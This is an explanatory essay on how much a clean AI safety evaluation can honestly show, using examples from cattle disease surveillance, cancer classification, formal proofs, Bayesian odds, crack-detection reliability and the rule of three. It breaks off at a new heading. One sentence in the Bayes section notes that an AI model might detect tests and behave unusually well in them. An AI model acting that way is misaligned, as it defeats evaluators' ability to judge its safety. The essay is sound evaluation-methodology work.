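# "No Harm Found" and "Verified Safe": What a Clean Safety Test Can Honestly Claim

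## What a clean test result says and what it leaves open

A safety test is a search for harm. Vets test cattle blood for a virus, and AI developers send a model dangerous requests to see whether it gives dangerous answers. When testers don't find the harm they looked for, the result is clean, and people act on it by exporting the cattle or releasing the model. Testers often overstate a clean result by reporting that there was no harm to find, when they know only that their search found none.

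Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI assistant will help people do damage. Its testers send the assistant 520 harmful requests, typed in English, once each. A grading program checks every answer and marks none as harmful. The company's website then calls the assistant "verified safe". The company is invented, but the number comes from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes as one of the two most widely cited of its kind.

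Those two words on the website could stand for any of four statements:

1. Nobody checked.
2. Somebody checked and found nothing.
3. The check rules out harm above a stated level, within a stated scope.
4. Harm is impossible.

### What each statement needs as support

A "verified safe" label can cover things nobody checked. If the assistant also answers in Spanish and reads photographs, and the company replaces the underlying model a month later, the label still covers all of it, though the testers looked at none of it. Anyone willing to record that nobody checked can do so without evidence. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which grades the evidence that chemicals and other exposures cause cancer, has a category that includes such cases. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for those grades, uses "inadequate evidence" both for studies too poor to settle the matter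 and for no studies at all. Agents that fit no other group generally go into Group 3, "not classifiable". Under the rulebook, this is "not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety".

To support the claim "We checked and found nothing", testers need to record which version of the assistant they tested, which requests they sent, how many times they tried each one, and what they counted as harmful. This record is easy to supply because the claim is only about what the testers observed. The claim stays true even if the test was worthless because it could not have detected harm.

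The report's value depends on the check's sensitivity and scope. Sensitivity is the probability that the check finds harm that is present. If a blood test picks up 90 of every 100 infected cows, its sensitivity is 90 percent. The other ten cows get false negatives, which are clean results on something that does contain the harm. Scope is the set of items, conditions and kinds of harm the check covered. Good sensitivity does not make up for the wrong scope, because even an excellent blood test will miss the virus if it is used on the wrong herd.

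Sensitivity also means different things for a single test and for a whole campaign of tests. The World Organisation for Animal Health sets the rules by which countries show that their livestock is free of a disease. Its *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022) defines the sensitivity of a single test much as above, but defines the sensitivity of a survey as the probability that it would detect the infection if the population were infected. That probability depends on how common one assumes the infection to be. A survey that would almost certainly detect a disease in a tenth of the herd may easily miss it in one cow out of ten thousand. Likewise, in the assistant's test, the grader might catch 99 of every 100 harmful answers it is given, and the run of 520 could still have almost no chance of containing one.

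Anthropic's published report on its model Claude 2, which Kaur revisits, shows how a false negative can arise. Testers used 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. Four prompts drew an answer that the testers judged more harmful than a standard refusal. In one flagged case, the prompt threw the model off in only about half of the sampled answers. A tester who sent that prompt once, as the company in the example does, would have had roughly even odds of a clean result.

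Once a tester knows the scope and sensitivity of a test, they can try to make the third statement, that harm above a stated level is ruled out. WOAH acknowledges in its code that scientific methods cannot give absolute certainty that a disease is absent. It instead asks a country to show, to a chosen level of confidence, that the infection, "if present, is present in less than a specified proportion of the population". This takes much more evidence than a record of the search. The country needs to give the number of animals tested, how the vets chose them, how good the test is, how the infection clusters, and an argument that the animals tested resemble the ones the claim is about. For 520 independent requests with no harmful answer, the level is a little under 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, and it applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Even then, evidence of infection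 at any prevalence normally voids a country's claim to be free of the disease, however many clean samples came before.

IARC has a category of about this strength, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". For humans, it requires several high-quality studies that agree with each other, cover the full range of known human exposures, and leave little statistical room for an effect. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the cancer sites, populations, exposure levels and lengths of observation in those studies, and the rulebook says that a very small risk "can never be excluded".

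No number of passed tests can prove that harm is impossible. A test of 520 requests leaves out every other request a person could type, and an assistant whose wording depends partly on chance may answer the same request differently next time. If one request in a billion produced a harmful answer, the assistant would almost certainly pass a test of 520 requests, or even 520,000.

### What a proof can add

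Mathematical proof avoids the problem of sampling because a proof about a program can cover every input at once. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages the machine for all the others), say that this kind of verification can establish the absence of bugs, while testing shows only their presence. But a proof covers only the particular property that someone wrote down, and it holds only if its assumptions are true.

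The seL4 developers are unusually open about what their proofs depend on. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of chip have to be right, about 1,200 lines of start-up code have to leave the kernel in a proper state, and the hardware has to work as the formal model predicts, which it does not if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing, so it does not cover an attacker who works out a secret from how long an operation takes.

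Assumptions of this sort sometimes turn out to be false. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about all of xv6, a small kernel of 6,657 lines, built with AI agents in 102 days. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal model of the processor, which the proof assumes is correct.

A proof also does not show that the specification was the right one. In *Pre-QED* (2026), the specification is a test harness, a short program that calls a software library, and the proof covers exactly the calls that the harness makes. It does not extend to programs that use the library differently. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and proved, names the remaining risk as "a correct proof of a wrong specification" and relies on human reviewers to catch it. In the extreme case, the theorem is empty and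 passes the proof checker "while establishing nothing", in the words of *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems.

AI has made proofs of ordinary software much easier to produce, so "proved" will probably appear on more products, and sometimes the claim will be justified. It is harder to see how proofs would help the company with the assistant, because somebody would first have to define "harmful answer" precisely enough for a proof checker, for every request in every language.

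### From the item to the label

A check has six parts. The item is the assistant as people will use it. The test is the 520 requests and the way the testers send them. The observation is the file of 520 answers. The finding is the grader's count of harmful answers, which is zero. The claim is a sentence about the assistant, perhaps "it does not give harmful answers". The label is "verified safe". Social scientists have long worried about errors in chains like this. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) borrows a framework from political science in which errors arise from mismatches between levels, for instance when a scoring procedure misses part of the concept it is supposed to capture.

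Getting an observation from a test is mostly mechanical, but turning an item into a test requires someone to make choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the outcome of red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model and look for its weaknesses) can change considerably with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model has. These choices don't make the result misleading if they are reported with it, but usually they aren't.

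The finding depends on the scoring rule as well as on the answers observed. "No harmful answers" means "no answers that this grader, under this rule, marked as harmful". Kaur points out that the rule defines the event testers count. A stricter grader that also flags borderline answers would produce a higher harm rate from the same assistant and the same 520 answers. So a company can get a clean result by building a safer assistant or by choosing a more lenient grader, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

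The largest jump is from a finding about 520 requests to a claim about whatever people will type. In Kaur's formal version, let Q be the mix of requests in the test and P the mix in real use. A clean run limits the average rate of harm over Q. It doesn't limit the rate over P without an assumption that links the two, because all the harm might come from a type of request that is rare in Q and common in P. To see how safe that assumption is, Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. This gap is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it appears, because the queries came from ordinary use, and a collection of attacks ought to look different. It matters more whether AdvBench resembles what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no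 large public collection of attack traffic that could settle this.

When a test claim is shortened to a label, it usually loses the date, the version, the language, the grader and the number 520. Auditors use fixed wordings to prevent this, while a file scanner that prints "safe" when its engine matched nothing leaves out the details by design. The word left on the company's website, "safe", has at least two meanings. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and advises writers to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" or "slip resistant" floor. The food additive rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, similarly define "safe" as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists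 that a substance is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. They also state that nobody can establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty. So an expert may write "safe" to mean that the remaining risk is tolerable, while a customer takes it to mean that there is none. "Verified" makes this worse because in computing it also describes software that comes with a mathematical proof.

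### Holding the claim against the test

In *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tell policymakers to catch these jumps by asking what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They argue that the same high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and largely fails to support a claim about "general reasoning".

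The company's claim, "verified safe", names no harm, users or conditions, so on its face it covers everything. But the company tested only one version of the assistant and used one grader. A claim that matches the test would be "This version gave no answer that our grader marked as harmful when we sent it 520 harmful requests in English, once each."

Salaudeen and colleagues wrote mainly about claims of ability, though they say that the method also works for claims about risk. A model that answers hard chemistry questions correctly has shown that it can answer them, but one that gives no harmful answers may be harmless or may have been given requests too clumsy to draw the harm out. For a clean result, then, "do the two match?" has to include whether the test would have found the harm if it had been there. The company has no figure for that because it never tried its 520 requests on an assistant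 already known to misbehave.

### Why the mistake can be honest

People can turn "we found nothing" into "there is nothing" without lying. The two sound alike, and people swap them in daily life without trouble. Someone who looks in the fridge and sees no milk, for example, will report that there is no milk. Inside a company, the swap can also happen in stages. The tester writes that 520 requests produced no harmful answer, a manager sums this up as "testing found no harm", and the person who writes the website sees only the summary. Salaudeen and colleagues say that companies and researchers may overstate a model's abilities "intentionally or unintentionally".

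Scientists with statistical training also mistake a failure to find an effect for evidence that there is none. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025), Murphy, Merz and colleagues read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals. Each article mentioned a nonsignificant result, meaning that the data did not show an effect clearly enough to count as evidence for one. The researchers estimate that 76 to 85 percent of such articles treated the result as showing that there was no effect. This estimate may be too high, because they counted soft phrases such as "the groups were similar", and when an article had several relevant passages, they chose the one that best revealed what its authors thought, which was very often the mistaken one. But even for explicit claims that the effect is absent in the wider population, the estimate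 is 54 to 62 percent. Murphy and colleagues think the most obvious explanation is that the authors believe what they wrote. Only 4 to 8 percent of the articles explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed but the study had missed it.

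## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", often quoted to warn against reading too much into a clean result, is false as a general rule. In a blog post, Cook (2011) points out that it would be correct if "proof" replaced "evidence". Biologists believe the dodo is extinct because nobody has seen one in three centuries, which is very good evidence even though a dodo could in principle still be alive. The same reasoning misled scientists about the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils and thought had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

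The dodo was a large flightless bird on an island where people now live, so somebody would almost certainly have noticed a survivor. The coelacanth lives in deep water, where hardly anyone was looking. Scientists probably wouldn't have seen one even if it still existed, so their failure to see one was weak evidence that it was extinct.

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Some of these arguments are good, although textbooks usually list the form as a fallacy. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives the example of someone who looks for their keys on a bookshelf, sees only books, and concludes that the keys are not there. Astronomers reasoned the same way about Vulcan, a planet some of them had proposed to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit. After repeated searches found nothing, they concluded that it did not exist.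 In both cases, the search should have found the object if it had been there.

The slogan seems to come from a dispute among geologists. In 1895 Thomas Sheppard argued that an ice sheet could have covered part of England even if it had left no moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at the front of a glacier. He credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself used an absence as evidence. He argued against the theory that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces in countless places and geologists had found hardly any.

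In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober worked out the principle behind Bell's argument. On his account, failing to find something is strong evidence of its absence when the search would very probably have found it if it were there. When the search had little chance of finding it, the failure is still evidence, but so weak that people feel free to call it no evidence.

Matthew Brewer, who writes on the philosophy of geology, thinks scientists are sometimes right to treat an absence as evidence even when they had little chance of finding anything, because it gives them a provisional basis for investigating related hypotheses. That seems reasonable for geologists trying to date the start of plate tectonics, who lose some research time if their working assumption is wrong. If a company released an AI assistant on the same basis and was wrong, its users would bear the consequences.

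### What a clean result does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a clean result should count. It requires the check's specificity as well as its sensitivity. Specificity is the probability of a clean result when the harm is absent, so a check with 95 percent specificity raises a false alarm on 5 of every 100 harmless items.

The rule gives the probability of harm after a clean result, with the upright bar standing for "given":

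P(harm | clean) = P(clean | harm) × P(harm) / P(clean)

The same formula with "no harm" in place of "harm" gives the probability that the item is harmless. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(clean) and leaves a statement about odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × P(clean | harm) / P(clean | no harm)

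The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the chance of a false negative, 1 − sensitivity, and its denominator is the specificity. So a clean result multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Suppose that one in ten assistants has a dangerous habit, and that a check for the habit has 95 percent specificity. If its sensitivity is 90 percent, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. A clean result then lowers the odds that an assistant has the habit from 1:9 to about 1:85, a probability of about 1.2 percent. If its sensitivity is only 20 percent, the ratio is about 0.84, and a clean result lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent. The testers could write "we checked and found nothing" in either case.

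Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 assistants, 100 have the habit and 900 do not. The better check passes 10 assistants with the habit and 855 without it, so 10 of the 865 assistants with a clean result have the habit. The worse check passes 80 with the habit and also 855 without it, so 80 of its 935 clean results come from assistants with the habit.

| Sensitivity | A clean result multiplies the odds of harm by | Probability of harm afterwards |
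|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 10% |

A clean result is evidence that harm is absent whenever the ratio is below 1, meaning that harm would have made a clean result less likely. In the bottom row of the table, the check goes off as often on harmless assistants as on dangerous ones, so a clean result is not evidence either way. If the sensitivity were below 5 percent, a clean result would be slight evidence of harm. An AI model that detects tests and behaves unusually well in them could cause this.

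The final probability also depends on the starting one. If half of all such assistants had the habit, a clean result from the better check would leave a 9.5 percent chance of harm instead of 1.2 percent. Testers therefore cannot calculate the probability of harm from their test alone, but they can calculate the ratio, and readers who disagree about the starting odds can each apply it to their own.

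### Studies that could not have found the effect

Medical researchers have long misread clean results from insensitive studies. They call a study's sensitivity its "power", which depends on the size of the effect. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a trial "negative" when it shows no statistically significant difference between two treatments. They cite a review of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference in how well the treatments worked.

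One of their examples is a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

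By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant difference by luck, so its specificity is 95 percent. With a sensitivity of 5 percent, the likelihood ratio in the formula for the odds is 0.95/0.95, or 1. The researchers could therefore learn nothing from the lack of significance alone about whether the difference they cared about existed.

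Mistakes of this kind can delay a useful treatment. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five showed a statistically significant effect. Other researchers pooled all 24 and found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 percent. Doctors had taken a long time to appreciate this because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

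In several large projects that repeated published experiments, researchers counted a replication as successful when neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Replication of null results* that almost anyone can achieve this kind of success by making the studies small enough. AI developers who want clean evaluations have a similar incentive to run weak tests, which cost less than strong ones and are more likely to find no harm.

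Scientists do not always overclaim. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 18 of 63 statements in abstracts said flatly that there was no effect, while the other 45 were more careful or more ambiguous. That is a better record than Murphy and colleagues found in psychology, but a statement needed little caution to be counted among the 45. One, for example, said that the results "suggest" that capuchin monkeys lack a certain behaviour.

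*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends that biologists use equivalence tests, among other methods. Researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether their data rule out effects of that size or larger. If so, they can claim that any effect is smaller than that. This is a more modest claim than "no effect", and a study of finite size can support it.

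### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a similar requirement without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Under the "severity requirement" in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test.

If an assistant has the dangerous habit, the probability that a check exposes it is the check's sensitivity. A clean result from the 90 percent check therefore goes a good way towards meeting the requirement for claiming that the assistant does not have the habit. A clean result from the 20 percent check falls far short, because an assistant with the habit would pass four times out of five. Mayo and the Bayesians agree at least that judging a clean result requires knowing the check's sensitivity.

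A Bayesian uses a test's sensitivity to revise the probability of harm, while Mayo uses it to judge how well the test has probed the claim, which she treats as separate from how probable the claim is. If only one assistant in 1,000 has the habit and the testers use the check with 20 percent sensitivity, a Bayesian can correctly report after a clean result that the chance of harm is below 0.1 percent. But it was already 0.1 percent before the test, and by Mayo's standard the claim is still almost untested. Mayo's approach seems safer for a company's safety report, because customers who read "99.9 percent likely to be safe" under the heading "Test results" will think the test established that figure.

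Mayo's main target is the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that compares two hypotheses. One of her complaints is that the two may leave out other possibilities. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that 90 percent of swans are white. Yet it barely counts against the possibility that only 30 percent are white. Similarly, 520 harmless answers overwhelmingly favour the hypothesis that an assistant never gives harmful answers over the hypothesis that it gives them half the time. But they barely favour it over the hypothesis that the assistant gives them once in 10,000 requests, because such an assistant would still give 520 harmless answers in a row about 95 percent of the time. Mayo accepts that this is a problem for Bayes factor tests and not for Bayesian reasoning in general. A Bayesian can avoid it by considering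 every possible rate of harm instead of two.

Mayo's other complaint is about how researchers obtained the data. Suppose a team keeps changing its requests and its grader until a run comes back clean, and then reports that run. A dangerous assistant would very probably have passed eventually, so for Mayo the claim of safety has not passed a severe test. A Bayes factor calculated from the last run alone is the same whether that run was the team's first attempt or its twentieth. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) defend the Bayesian side in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They argue that severity matters to Bayesians because a test of a specific, risky prediction can be expected to yield stronger evidence, and they fault Mayo's account for neglecting how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. The statistician Christian Robert, in *Error and Inference* (2011), does not see why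 a Bayes factor should fail Mayo's requirement if ordinary significance tests meet it.

This decades-old argument will not end soon, but less of it matters for clean results than one might fear. If the team discloses all twenty runs, a Bayesian can account for the nineteen failures and will be as unimpressed as Mayo. Hiding the failures will mislead readers who use either method.

### Measuring sensitivity with known cases

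Testers who don't know how sensitive their check is can easily overestimate it. To measure the sensitivity, they need cases where they already know the harm is present.

The simplest version is a positive control, a known case of the harm that goes through the check along with everything else. A laboratory testing blood for a virus can include a sample it knows is infected. If that sample comes back clean, the laboratory has to throw out the batch's other clean results. If the check flags it, the staff know the check can find the virus, though one sample doesn't show how often it does.

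To estimate a rate, testers need many known cases that differ from each other. In a method called seeding, they hide these among harmless items, without telling the people or programs doing the checking which are which, and count how many the check finds. The company with the 520 requests could seed its test at two points. It could add harmful answers to those its grading program reads, to measure the grader's sensitivity. It could also send all 520 requests to several assistants it knows to be dangerous, which would cost more but would measure the sensitivity of the whole test.

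Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks have measured how reliably their methods find them since at least the early 1970s. These methods include ultrasound, X-rays, penetrating dyes and eddy currents, which are small electric currents that a crack disturbs. Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so engineers describe a method with a probability-of-detection curve, which gives its sensitivity for each crack size. A handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, hosted on the AFGROW website, defines each point on the curve as the share of all cracks of that size that representative inspectors will detect in a defined environment. A curve for skilled inspectors in a bright workshop may not apply to tired inspectors working under a wing at night.

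The curve usually starts near zero for tiny cracks and climbs towards 100 percent. According to AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, engineers commonly summarise it by the crack size at which detection reaches 90 percent, called a90. They estimate a90 from a limited number of specimens, so their estimate may be too small by chance. To guard against that, they use the upper end of a 95 percent confidence bound, called a90/95, which is the crack size that inspectors find at least 90 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence.

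AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* recommends using at least 60 cracks of different sizes to draw the curve when inspectors record only whether they found each one. Adding very large cracks hardly helps, because every inspector finds them, so they don't show where detection starts to fail. Similarly, a company that tested its grader only on blatantly harmful answers wouldn't learn where the grader starts to miss harm.

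The handbook also recommends including at least twice as many uncracked places as cracked ones, to measure false alarms. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), written for NASA, explains that an inspector who calls every spot a flaw will detect 100 percent of the flaws. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the specificity. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, commissioned a trial that measured both for eddy-current systems on riveted sections of aircraft skin. Some systems reliably found cracks as small as 0.040 inches, about a millimetre, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of calls.

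### Why 29 out of 29

NASA also accepts a shorter test for a single crack size. An inspector examines at least 29 specimens with cracks of that size and must find every crack.

The test uses 29 different cracks because an inspector who finds exactly 90 percent of cracks of this size has a chance of about 0.047 (0.9 to the 29th power) of finding them all. With 28 cracks the chance would be 0.052, just over the 5 percent limit. Less able inspectors have an even smaller chance, so "95 percent confidence" means that an inspector who falls short of 90 percent will pass less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that an inspector who passes is 95 percent likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how many good inspectors there were to begin with.

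An inspector who misses even one of the 29 cracks fails, because an inspector who finds 90 percent of cracks would find at least 28 of the 29 about one time in five. AFGROW warns against rescuing a failed test by inspecting the same specimens again and counting 58 inspections. Cracks differ in how they respond to the equipment, so a second look at the same crack is not an independent trial. Similarly, if the company tried its test 29 times on one dangerous assistant, it would learn how often the test catches that assistant, but not how often it catches dangerous assistants in general.

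The rule fails many good inspectors. Someone who finds 95 percent of cracks will pass only about 23 percent of the time, and someone who finds 99 percent will pass about 75 percent of the time. NASA accepts this because a missed crack in a crewed spacecraft can kill people, whereas failing a competent inspector wastes time and money. Cracked specimens are also difficult to make. The guidebook by Koshti and colleagues describes an alternative that needs as few as ten, because it uses the strength of the signal from each crack instead of a yes or no. But engineers then have to assume that the signal strengths follow a bell curve, which they can hardly check with ten specimens.

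Once engineers know the smallest crack an inspection can reliably detect, they can say what "no crack found" means. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* lists 1.27 millimetres for eddy currents and 1.91 millimetres for penetrating dye. The figures are based on surface cracks in flat aluminium panels, and the source describes them as plausible rather than definite. After a clean eddy-current inspection of a similar part, an engineer can say there is probably no crack larger than about 1.3 millimetres.

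The probability that a part still has a crack after passing inspection depends on how common such cracks were beforehand. If the inspection detects 90 percent of cracks of a given size and wrongly flags 1 percent of parts without one, a clean result cuts the odds of a crack about tenfold. If one part in 100 had a crack of that size, about one in 1,000 of the parts that pass will still have one.

The engineer has learned much less about smaller cracks, and NASA's practice takes this into account. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) explains that the analysts who study how parts break assume a crack of the reliably detectable size is there and calculate how it would grow. So when an inspector reports no crack, the analysts still work out what would happen if there were one just small enough to miss.

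### Planted defects and real ones

One objection to seeding is that it measures how well a check finds planted defects, and real ones may be harder to find. A notch an engineer cuts into a metal plate may be straighter, cleaner and easier to spot than a crack that grew over years of use. Likewise, an assistant that a company deliberately trained to misbehave will probably do so more crudely than one that went wrong by accident.

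In the earlier example, a clean result from a check with 90 percent sensitivity cut the probability of harm from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. If that sensitivity was measured on planted cases, and the check finds only 60 percent of real ones, the probability of harm after a clean result is about 4.5 percent, nearly four times as high.

Koshti and colleagues require planted flaws to give signals that match those of natural flaws or are weaker, so that any error understates the inspector's ability. For metal parts, NASA's standard uses fatigue cracks, which engineers make by loading the metal repeatedly, on the assumption that these are at least as hard to find as many natural cracks. If engineers use notches instead, they may have to convert the signals with a "transfer function", a formula that estimates the signal a natural crack of similar size would produce. They may also need to correct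 for differences in shape, material and surface finish between the specimen and the real part.

These precautions narrow the gap but don't close it. Koshti and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors have not always performed as well in the field as in the demonstration, since no demonstration can reproduce every condition. They recommend that engineers keep monitoring the background signal from real parts and the readings from calibration blocks with known flaws. These checks can reveal that an instrument has drifted or an inspector has become careless, but they are much less useful for discovering that some type of natural crack was always harder to find than the planted ones.

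People can also keep using a sensitivity figure long after they have forgotten where it came from. When Parker and colleagues traced NASA's standard detectable crack sizes back to the early Space Shuttle programme, they found that some rested on undocumented engineering judgement and others on unnamed data. The original analysis of the test data contained mathematical errors, and its methods overstated how well inspectors performed. In most cases the standard sizes did not match what the original tests supported. NASA's successful use of these sizes on many programmes is some reassurance, but certified inspectors can skip the individual 90 percent demonstration because of them.

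Seeding is still useful, because the objection is much weaker when a check misses the planted defects. If those defects were at least as easy to find as real ones, a check that missed most of them will miss most real ones too. If the company's 520 requests got nothing harmful from an assistant it had deliberately made dangerous, the company would have good reason to distrust its clean result, even if nobody could say how closely the planted defect resembled a real one.

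## How much a run of tests with no failures can show

Even if the company's grader never misses a harmful answer and its 520 requests are typical of what people will type, the clean result could still be luck. How high the true harm rate could plausibly be depends on the number of tries.

### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate, the probability that any one answer is harmful. If the answers are independent, meaning that one harmful answer makes the next neither more nor less likely, the probability that n answers in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5 percent:

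(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 520 answers in a test are clean, the upper bound on the assistant's harm rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. For 2,100 clean answers, it is 0.14 percent, or about 1 in 701. An assistant with a harm rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. NASA's test with 29 cracks uses the same formula. If an inspector finds all 29, the upper bound on the inspector's miss rate is 9.8 percent.

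When p is small, the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 has the approximate solution p ≈ 3/n. This follows from taking natural logarithms of both sides, because the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in a medical article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" For 520 answers, the rule gives 0.577 percent, and the exact figure is 0.574 percent.

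Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. They recommend using it when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3 percent, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

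The company's test cannot rule out a harm rate of 1 in 174, which at a million uses a day would mean about 5,700 harmful answers daily. The testers would need about three million clean answers to lower the bound to one harmful answer a day.

The formula covers only harmful answers that the grader catches. If the grader catches 90 percent of them, the company has to divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it to 0.64 percent. If the grader catches half, the bound doubles.

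The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be much lower. A Bayesian gets a best estimate by combining the result with a prior, which describes how likely each harm rate seemed before the test. After a clean run, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average rates of 0.19 percent and 0.10 percent for the same 520 clean answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends using whatever is known beforehand, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for people making their own decisions, but in a safety report the prior would come from the company that wants to sell the assistant, so the plain bound is harder to abuse.

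### What a clean run does to the odds

Kaur calculates the likelihood ratio of a clean run by comparing two possible assistants, a worse one with harm rate p and a better one with half that rate. Halving the harm rate is, according to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The ratio is:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the worse assistant has a 59.4 percent chance of handling 520 requests without a failure, and the better one has a 77.1 percent chance, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still give the worse one a 44 percent chance after a clean run.

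The table shows how quickly the requirements grow. "Odds" here means the odds that the assistant is the worse of the two.

| Harm rate of the worse assistant | Its chance of passing 520 requests | Clean requests needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
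| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right column depends on the stakes. If a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, it should ask for a hundredfold cut in those odds. The company could meet that demand in an afternoon for a harm rate of 1 in 100, but it would need nearly a million independent requests for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

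Kaur also calculates that a clean run of 520 requests is stronger evidence than a single failure if the harm rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker if the rate is lower. At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If the worse assistant's harm rate is 1 in 100, a clean run and a single failure both favour the better assistant. In 520 tests, the worse one would give about five harmful answers and the better one between two and three, so a single failure fits the better one more closely. A single failure counts against the assistant only when the worse one's harm rate is below about 1 in 375. A clean run is stronger evidence than such a failure only in the narrow range between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. If the question is whether the assistant can produce any harmful answer at all, one failure that testers can reproduce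 nearly settles it, while a clean run barely helps.

Kaur then compares eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 items, enough to give an assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 100 less than a 5 percent chance of passing. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same standard requires 2,995 items, but the largest suite has 2,100. An assistant with this lower harm rate would pass StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful requests, 73.1 percent of the time.

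The suites do worse at comparing models. If one model has a harm rate of 1 in 100 and another has half that, testers need about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The largest suite gives them a 59 percent chance, and AdvBench gives them a 23 percent chance.

This is mostly an audit of size, because the calculation uses only one fact about each suite, the number of items. The harm rates are assumptions, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative" because developers publish so few. Two of the eight suites don't count harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 harmless requests to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight to support releasing models. These details don't affect the main conclusion that a few hundred or a few thousand items can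 rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000.

### Requests that are not independent

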